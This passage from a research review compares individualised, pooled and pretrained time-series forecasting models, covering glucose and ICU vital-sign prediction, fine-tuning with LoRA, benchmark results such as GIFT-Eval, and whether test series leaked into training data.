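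The individual networks were no better than repeating the last reading, but that is weak evidence against individualised forecasts in general. Each network used only the last four readings, taken 15 minutes apart. Even a linear regression on those readings, with five coefficients and about 4,400 examples per person, should have done at least as well as repeating the last reading, which is one of the forecasts it can produce. Shen and Kleinberg's individual networks used two hours of readings at 5-minute intervals. After seven weeks, their error one hour ahead was 22 mg/dL, less than half the 46 to 47 mg/dL in this study.

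In *Double-Layer Simplified Complex Interval Neural Network Stacking for Blood Glucose Prediction*, training a separate network for each patient also gave better forecasts for all ten patients tested, and it cut the average absolute error by 15% to 17.5% for five of them. The sample was small, however, and at least four of the patients had type 2 diabetes.

In Thomsen and colleagues' study, fine-tuning reduced the pooled network's error by at most 3%. After fine-tuning, people with more data of their own had lower errors, by 0.11 mmol/L for every 1,000 extra examples (about ten days of readings). Fine-tuning cannot explain most of this difference, because it lowered the average error by no more than 0.06 mmol/L. Another possible reason is that people who wear their sensors more consistently may also have steadier glucose.

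The racial mix made little difference. Raising the White share from 0 to 100% shifted the difference in the pooled network's error between Black and White participants by 0.04 mmol/L, to the disadvantage of Black participants. This shift was statistically significant but only about 2% of the error. After fine-tuning it was 0.02 mmol/L and no longer significant, although the confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.05) still included 0.04.

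The pooled network's error was 0.48 mmol/L higher for children under 18 than for adults. This gap was 12 times as large as the racial gap, and fine-tuning reduced it only to 0.41 mmol/L. Children made up 40% of the participants. Thomsen and colleagues varied the racial mix but not the age mix, so their results do not show whether training on more children would have helped or whether children's glucose is harder to predict.

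Zghal, Cremona and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients*, tested whether data from adults can help. They studied 84 insulin-pump users aged 12 to 17, who exercised as usual and recorded about 10 days of data each. Networks trained on one adolescent's record alone forecast poorly. Zghal and colleagues then compared two forms of pretraining, both followed by fine-tuning on the first part of the adolescent's record:

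- Training on the other 83 adolescents.
- Training on 380 adults, who each had about four weeks of data, and then on the other 83 adolescents.

The second worked better. The adults supplied about 13 times as many days of data as the adolescents, so the extra data evidently outweighed the differences between the two groups.

The table gives the average error of the better method and the share of forecasts that missed a low reading. The Clarke error grid, a standard chart that sorts glucose forecasts by how dangerous their errors are, defines a miss as a forecast well inside the normal range when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. Closed-loop pumps adjust insulin automatically, while users of open-loop pumps set it themselves.

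| Minutes ahead | Error, closed-loop pumps (mg/dL) | Error, open-loop pumps (mg/dL) | Missed lows, closed-loop | Missed lows, open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.51 | 6.71 | 0.32% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 14.33 | 12.85 | 1.04% | 1.09% |
| 30 | 20.09 | 18.23 | 1.98% | 1.95% |

Only 2% of forecasts missed a low, but the adolescents' glucose was below 70 mg/dL only about 2.5% of the time. If the last two days, which Zghal and colleagues used for testing, were typical, the network missed about one in eight low readings at 10 minutes and four in five at 30 minutes. In many of these misses, the forecast was only slightly late. Even so, a small average error 30 minutes ahead does not mean that the network can warn of a low. Relatively few of the 30 studies reviewed by Alqarni and colleagues tested whether using such forecasts improved patients' glucose control.

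Some misses came from situations that were rare in the training data. One adolescent took several insulin doses when their glucose was already low after long exercise, and the network reacted too late. It had probably learned that people usually take insulin with a meal or when their glucose is high. At 30 minutes, the average error was 27.01 mg/dL for thirty adolescents who injected insulin and 19.61 for the pump users. Both stages of pretraining had used only pump users, but injections also leave a less detailed record of insulin doses, so the training population may not explain the gap.

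### Patients in intensive care

Intensive care produces detailed records, but often for only a few days. *A Simple Modeling Framework For Prediction In The Human Glucose-Insulin System* (2019) contrasts intensive care patients with type 2 diabetes patients, whose best model parameters usually drift over a much longer time. In intensive care, the best parameters can change abruptly as the patient improves or declines, and staff intervene every few hours. An individual model therefore has to learn from a short recent window.

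*Predicting Individual Physiologically Acceptable States for Discharge* (2017) compared three predictions of the vital signs at which doctors would consider a child ready to leave intensive care. For heart rate, the typical error was 25.9 beats a minute using normal values for the child's age, 19.1 using a curve fitted to children in intensive care, and 16.4 using a neural network given the child's first 12 hours of data. Switching from the general population to children in intensive care reduced this error more than adding the child's own data did. For systolic blood pressure, the errors were 13.4, 12.3 and 9.9 mmHg, so the child's own data helped more.

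In *Vital Signs Prediction for COVID-19 Patients in ICU*, Youssef Ali Amer, Wouters and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts made with and without the patient's own records in the training data, using 185 patients with about 50 records each. For every forecast, their method found the most similar past records and fitted a small model to them. With six vital signs as inputs, forecasts up to about three hours ahead were better when the training data included the patient's own records. With three vital signs, including those records made no significant difference.

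Even the first result may overstate the value of personal data, because the version that included the patient's own records split the records at random. In the same team's earlier study of patients on ordinary wards, *Vital Signs Prediction and Early Warning Score Calculation*, more than half of the most similar records came from other patients.

Some evidence on blood pressure favours individual models. *Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit* compared a general model with individual ones on about 25 patients. The within-patient correlation between estimated and measured systolic pressure was 0.23 for the general model and 0.39 for the individual ones. However, the individual models were more complex, and both kinds estimated current pressure instead of forecasting it.

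In *ICare-DT*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a pooled network adapts to a patient through its inputs alone. They trained it on 140,473 intensive-care stays. Every hour, it uses the patient's new measurements to update its forecast of whether heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen saturation will cross the average level in the training data. They measured accuracy as the probability that the network ranks a patient who crosses that level above one who does not.

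Forecasts that used the record up to hour 12, 18 or 30 were 0.073 to 0.153 more accurate than forecasts of the same period made at hour 6. A later forecast is also closer to the event, so Li and colleagues checked whether the patient's own data were responsible for the improvement. On validation data, they replaced the hours after hour 6 with those of another patient who had been in a similar state at hour 6. This lowered accuracy by 0.111 to 0.185.

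But simply using the patient's last reading as the forecast showed the same pattern. It was 0.115 to 0.188 more accurate than using the other patient's last reading. The network's gain from personal data could therefore come entirely from the latest measurement. On test data from the same database, the network beat the last reading in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 0.044. On a second database, with its parameters unchanged, it was significantly better than the last reading in only one of nine comparisons and worse in two.

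### Separate weights for each measurement

Heart rate and a blood test such as lactate are both series from the same patient, but the best way to forecast them may be very different. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, used 14 models to forecast 94 variables 24 hours ahead on five intensive-care databases. For each variable, they fitted a separate set of weights for averaging the 14 forecasts, and used the same weights for every patient. The terms "local" and "global" can be confusing here, because He and Chiang (2025), in *Simultaneous forecasting of vital sign trajectories in the ICU*, use "local" for a model of one vital sign and "global" for a model of several.

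The weighted averages had a squared error 6.1% to 11.0% lower than the best single model's, depending on the database. The reduction averaged 11.9% for the third of variables with the fewest measurements and 3.1% for the third with the most. In one database, staff recorded heart rate in most hours, and the weighted average for it gave no weight to the last value. Lactate had about 1/150 as many measurements, and the last value got the largest weight.

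Fracarolli and Riezler later added a tree model, LightGBM, fitted separately to each variable. It was the best single model on all five databases, but the combination's error was still 2.9% to 5.9% lower, a significant improvement on four of the five.

Separate weights for each variable reduced the error by an average of 9.2%, but a single set of weights for all 94 variables already reduced it by 7.1%. Fracarolli and Riezler also tried partial pooling across variables. They kept a fraction n/(n + 500) of each variable's own weights, where n is the number of measurements, and took the rest from a simple rule based on how the models ranked for that variable. This fraction has the same form as the T/(T + 8) used for the symptom panel.

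In early tests with half of the validation data, this shrinkage helped on all five databases. In the final test, with twice as much data to fit the weights, it helped only on the smallest database, made almost no difference on three, and lowered the gain by 2.4 percentage points on the fifth, HiRID. The shrinkage pulled good weights towards poor ones on HiRID, because there was enough data to fit separate weights well and the simple rule worked unusually badly.

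## What do pretrained forecasting models change?

Researchers who forecast glucose often train one network on many people and then fine-tune it for each user. Pretrained forecasting models, also called time-series foundation models, extend this pooling across fields. Their developers train one network on electricity demand, sales, weather, web traffic and many artificial series, and other people apply it to their own series. The forecast is zero-shot if nobody has adjusted the model's parameters to the target series.

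### The history as input

Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, describe a recent example from the AI company Mistral. A forecast takes four steps:

1. Divide the target's history into patches of 32 consecutive values, and standardise the values so that series of very different sizes look alike.
2. Pass the patches through a transformer, a network in which each patch can draw on the ones before it.
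3. Read off 21 quantiles for each future time step, up to 1,024 steps ahead.
4. Convert the quantiles back to the series' original units.

During training, the network forecasts series whose later values are known, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The parameters then stay fixed, and the user supplies only the past values of the target series. The largest version has 209 million parameters and takes about a tenth of a second to forecast from 2,048 past values on a server processor.

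Toto, a pretrained model from the monitoring company Datadog, learned from more than two trillion observations, about three-quarters of them from Datadog's own platform (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026, *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*). Artificial series make up a growing share of training data. Petralia and colleagues trained their network only on artificial series at first, then added real ones in a much shorter second stage.

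A pretrained model is a pooled model trained on an unusually varied panel of series. It can suit very different series because, as Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved, a single function of a series' history can reproduce the forecasts of many separate models.

### The training data as a prior

Suppose a developer trains a network on simulated patients like the clinic's, drawing each patient's mean from a distribution with mean 5 and variance 0.5. A well-trained network shrinks its forecasts by about the right amount, as the pooled linear model with several lags did. Given the scores 7, 4, 9 and 6, it forecasts about 5.5 without changing any parameters.

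Forecasting with a pretrained model is approximate Bayesian updating. The training collection acts as the prior, the series' history is the evidence, and the network combines them in a single calculation. *ForecastPFN* (2023) applied this idea by training a network on artificial series made of trends, seasonal patterns and noise. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) extends it to covariates by simulating variables that influence one another.

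The forecasts depend on the prior, and a poorly matched training collection does the most harm when a patient's history is short. If the simulated patients' means had a variance of 5 instead of 0.5, the network would give the patient's own average a weight of T/(T + 0.8) instead of T/(T + 8), and forecast 6.25 for the same four scores. For the clinic's real patients, its excess error after four days would be 0.71, compared with 0.33 for the right prior and 0.5 for the plain population average. After 100 days the errors would be almost the same, 0.039 with the mismatched prior and 0.037 with the right one.

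Real pretrained models have a further disadvantage in the symptom panel. Timestral standardises each history by its own mean and standard deviation, so the network's input does not show whether a patient averages 6.5 or 65. Its forecast cannot move towards 5, because the input does not show that 5 is typical. The clinic's other 99 patients do not affect the forecast unless the clinic supplies their records too.

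Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, warn against taking the Bayesian interpretation too literally. The theory behind it comes from outside time series and relies on specific assumptions about the mixture of tasks and the dependence between examples. It needs further justification for forecasting, where the input is a single path of dependent, often non-stationary observations. Petralia and colleagues add that models trained on quantiles approximate only the quantiles of the Bayesian forecast at each time step. Those quantiles do not show how errors on different days are related, which a shop needs to know to plan a week's stock.

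### When do classical methods catch up?

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) measured how much training data classical methods needed to match pretrained models on 30 data sets. They compared six zero-shot models from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families with four classical methods: repeating the last seasonal cycle, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and the tree model XGBoost. They trained the classical methods on the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training period. The break-even point was the smallest training size at which any classical method matched the best zero-shot model.

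- On 16 data sets, a zero-shot model stayed ahead at every training size.
- On 6, a classical method caught up with at most 5% of the data.
- On 8, a classical method caught up only with 20% or more.

The table gives examples. The errors are mean absolute scaled errors, and those of the classical methods are for the full training data.

| Data set | Training observations | Best zero-shot model | Best classical method | Break-even |
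|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand | 138,441 | 0.337 | 0.740 | none |
| M4 Weekly | 227 | 0.509 | 0.676 | none |
| Exchange rates | 4,552 | 1.742 | 1.615 | 91 |
| Flow of the Saugeen river | 14,244 | 1.117 | 1.105 | 712 |
| M3 Monthly | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 | 24 |
| Sunspots | 44,354 | 0.661 | 0.683 | 22,177 |

Oddly, the classical methods beat the zero-shot models on the sunspot series when trained on half of the data, but lost again when trained on all of it. The same happened on M4 Daily. Including these two, zero-shot models beat fully trained classical methods on 18 data sets.

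The six data sets with an early break-even were mostly smooth and persistent, such as exchange rates and wind power, and simple extrapolation is hard to beat on such series. But four basic features of each data set, including its length and the strength of its seasonal pattern, were not enough to predict its break-even category. A classifier that used them was right for 40% of the data sets, while always guessing "no break-even" would have been right for 53%.

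Jerome and Simon do recommend starting with a zero-shot model if there are fewer than 700 training observations and some seasonality. Ten data sets fit this description. On six of them, the classical methods could not be fitted at all to less than 20% of the history. With the full history, classical methods won on four of the ten.

A "late" break-even can still come after very few observations. On four of the eight data sets with a late break-even, the classical methods beat the pretrained models at the smallest size at which Jerome and Simon could fit them, 24 to 29 observations. On M3 Monthly, ARIMA beat the pretrained models with two years of data, and by a wide margin with all 49 observations.

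The study leaves the choice between pooled and individualised models largely open, because it never tested a pooled model trained on the whole panel. Where a data set contained many series, Jerome and Simon standardised a sample of them, usually 50, and averaged them into one. All the classical methods were individualised models of that single series. Averaging 50 series removes 98% of the noise variance if their fluctuations are independent, and leaves the pattern they share. The average is easier to forecast than any one hospital department or product.

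The study also did not test short histories. Its training sizes changed only how much data was used to fit the classical methods' parameters, and every method forecast from the full history before the test period, up to a limit. A product launched 21 weeks ago would give the pretrained model only 21 values.

The classical methods were handicapped too, because Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to at most the latest 200 observations. In 8 of the 16 data sets without a break-even point, 2% of the training data was more than 200 observations, so adding training data changed nothing for these two methods. Jerome and Simon also limited seasonal cycles to 24 steps, which rules out the daily cycle in 15-minute data. On the other hand, the pretrained models were not the strongest of 2026, and newer ones might push some break-even points later.

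### Does fine-tuning help?

Fine-tuning all of a large model's parameters on a small data set can easily overfit. A common alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA to it, where B and A are narrow matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while a correction of rank 8 has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288. The correction starts at zero, so training begins from the zero-shot forecast.

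Jerome and Simon found little benefit from fine-tuning. With all the training data, LoRA improved on the best zero-shot model on 16 of the 30 data sets, but the median improvement was 0.6%. It was more than 5% better on three data sets and more than 5% worse on eleven, and its error on M4 Weekly was 52% higher. Fine-tuning all the parameters beat the zero-shot models on only nine data sets.

Laglil and colleagues state in their abstract that fine-tuning consistently improves forecasts, but their results are more mixed. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, which has 120 million parameters, and the much smaller TTM-R3-PT on the data sets of GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark, and divided the data sets into thirds by number of observations. The table gives the average quantile loss relative to a seasonal repeat of past values, which scores 1.

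| Model | Data sets | Zero-shot | All parameters fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | small | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.477 |
| Chronos-2 | medium | 0.364 | 0.387 | 0.357 |
| Chronos-2 | large | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.301 |
| TTM-R3-PT | small | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.531 |
| TTM-R3-PT | medium | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.398 |
| TTM-R3-PT | large | 0.355 | 0.350 | 0.352 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced Chronos-2's loss by 2% to 3% on medium and large data sets but raised it by 13% on small ones. Laglil and colleagues base their positive conclusion about fine-tuning partly on how often it beat zero-shot forecasts across 15 combinations of field and forecast horizon. Some form of fine-tuning won 10 times for Chronos-2 and 11 times for TTM-R3-PT. But they compared the best of three forms of fine-tuning with one zero-shot forecast. If all four were equally good, fine-tuning would win about 11 times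 out of 15 by chance.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest, and what remains of the gap has plausible causes:

- **Data.** Laglil and colleagues fine-tuned on whole panels, 144,000 series in total, so the model could learn what the series of a panel have in common. Jerome and Simon fine-tuned on one averaged series at a time, some with fewer than 50 observations.
- **Models.** Jerome and Simon used older models. Chronos-2 and TTM-R3-PT had already trained on part of GIFT-Eval's training data, which probably left less for fine-tuning to add.
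- **Tuning.** Jerome and Simon's LoRA runs lasted at most 300 steps, with one example per step and a learning rate 50 times that of Laglil and colleagues, who used 4,000 steps and, for Chronos-2, 32 examples per step. Neither team adjusted the settings to each data set.

The last point probably matters a good deal, because the right amount of fine-tuning depends on how much data there is, as it did with the glucose networks. Fixed settings cannot suit both 49 observations and several million.

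### Adapting to a single series

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, fine-tune a pretrained model for one forecast, using only the target series' own history. Their method has four steps:

1. Search the history for earlier stretches that resemble the most recent one, and note what followed each of them.
2. Collect 15 such examples and add the five most recent ones.
3. Train a LoRA correction on these 20 examples for 15 steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's forecasts.
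4. Average the adapted and the original forecasts, with more weight on the original when the two differ a lot.

The last two steps limit how far the individual's data can pull the forecast away from the population's, as partial pooling does. Chen and colleagues tested the method with four pretrained models on six data sets whose series had at least 2,048 observations. The scaled error fell by 6.4% on average, and it fell in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and data set. Much of the average reduction came from Australian electricity demand, where the error fell by 23%, compared with about 3% across the other five data sets. With Chronos-2 on two larger benchmarks, the average reductions were 2.1% and 1.3%.

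In the same comparison, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the whole data set reduced the scaled error of the point forecasts in 12 of the 24 combinations but improved the quantile loss in only five. Fine-tuning can evidently improve the point forecast while making the range around it less reliable, so a forecaster should check both.

### Related series as input

A forecaster can supply related series at forecast time instead of training on them. *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2024) describes a model whose input contains the target's history and examples from other series in the same field. The aim is to get the benefits of fine-tuning without changing any parameters. For the clinic, the input could include other patients' records.

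Recent models also accept covariates and other series from the same period. Timestral combines information across the series at each point in time, which would help if a flu season moved all the patients' scores together. It would help less with estimating each patient's usual level, because the model standardises every patient's scores separately. In the tests on *fev-bench* described earlier, covariates helped Chronos-2 far more than related series did.

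*TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) treats forecasting as a regression inside the network. Each past time point is an example pairing covariates with an outcome, and the network predicts future outcomes from the covariates at those future times. The clinic could supply a patient's past doses and scores together with next week's planned doses. The evidence on covariates is strongest for a related task, filling gaps in a series. Covariates reduced the model's average error by 39% on 24 gap-filling tasks from six data sets, which were chosen because their covariates were informative.

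### How good are the strongest models?

Chen and Wang compiled results from GIFT-Eval in July 2026. Each score is a forecast's quantile loss relative to that of a seasonal repeat of past values, averaged over 97 tasks.

| Method | Type | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | individualised | 0.912 |
| DeepAR | pooled, trained on the data set | 0.853 |
| DLinear | pooled, trained on the data set | 0.846 |
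| N-BEATS | pooled, trained on the data set | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | pretrained, zero-shot | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | pretrained, zero-shot | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | pretrained, zero-shot | 0.485 |

Chronos-2's loss was 41% lower than that of the best pooled model trained on the data itself. Pretrained models have since extended that lead. Timestral's largest version came first on GIFT-Eval and two other benchmarks, TIME and *fev-bench*, and its 28-million-parameter version beat Chronos-2 on all three. But the pooled models in the table date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a tree model that uses prices and promotions, like those that won M5, so the 41% gap may not hold for a retailer with such data.

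*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) also found large gains over individualised methods on one energy data set. At 12 steps ahead, three pretrained models had percentage errors of just under 4%, compared with 14% for ARIMA. On network traffic, the best pretrained models had errors of 17%, compared with 22% for ARIMA.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which models forecast values that did not yet exist. The data streams included weather, river flow, bicycle hire and cryptocurrency prices. The table gives the average rank (1 is best) of nine of the 12 methods on ten data sets in June 2026.

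| Method | Rank, point forecasts | Rank, whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Moving average | 7.75 | 9.35 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.00 | 9.45 |
| Seasonal repeat | 9.00 | 10.00 |

Most pretrained models beat the classical ones, but Toto's point forecasts were worse than those of all four classical models, and TimesFM's distribution forecasts ranked below ARIMA's. Wen and colleagues conclude that rankings on fixed benchmarks do not carry over to live data, but one month on ten data sets is thin evidence for this. In their weekly July rankings of distribution forecasts, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and one other model each ranked first in at least one week, although the first three had done poorly on that measure in June. The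 live test also did not include a pooled model trained on the streams themselves.

### Were the test series in the training data?

Developers of pretrained models collect training series from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. If a model trained on a benchmark's test period, its score is weak evidence of how well it will forecast new data. Test data can also leak indirectly, because a neighbouring weather station's record of the same storm in the training data reveals much of what the model has to forecast.

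*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that unintentionally tested three pretrained models on data sets from their own training collections. It reports that their squared errors were 47% to 184% lower than those of the best models without this leak. An error cannot be more than 100% lower, so the figures probably mean that the other models' errors were 47% to 184% higher. Either way, the advantage was large, though some of it may have come from forecasting skill rather than the leak.

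Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect on daily rainfall. They confirmed, value by value, that the training files of Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, contained records from certain US rain gauges. They then compared its forecasts for 299 stretches of those records with its forecasts for 300 stretches from other gauges in the same network and years. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges from its training data. Five models from other families, whose published training lists do not include these gauges, also did worse on them, so these gauges were probably less predictable. After this adjustment, the data were consistent with an advantage from training on these records of at most 5% to 6% of the loss.

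To see when memorisation would start, researchers planted copies of rainfall records in a small training set and continued training six models from four families. Five of the models fitted the planted records detectably better after 8 to 80 exposures, and the sixth showed no effect after 320. In Chronos's original training, each day of a gauge's record appeared only about once, not counting blends with other series. TimesFM also learned from near-copies and blends, so removing the exact test series from its training data may not be enough.

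These results are reassuring about only one model and one kind of data. Rainfall is erratic, and about 73% of the days were dry. The results could differ for a more regular series or a model trained on a smaller collection. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which retraining Moirai without a benchmark's data worsened its scores on most of the affected data sets.

The lead on GIFT-Eval is too wide for a leak of 5% to explain, but nobody has measured leakage on that benchmark in the same way. Chen and Wang note that the three pretrained models were submitted as having no leakage, but this is based on the developers' documentation, not an independent audit. A forecaster with private data can avoid the problem by testing the models on a recent period of it that no developer could have had.
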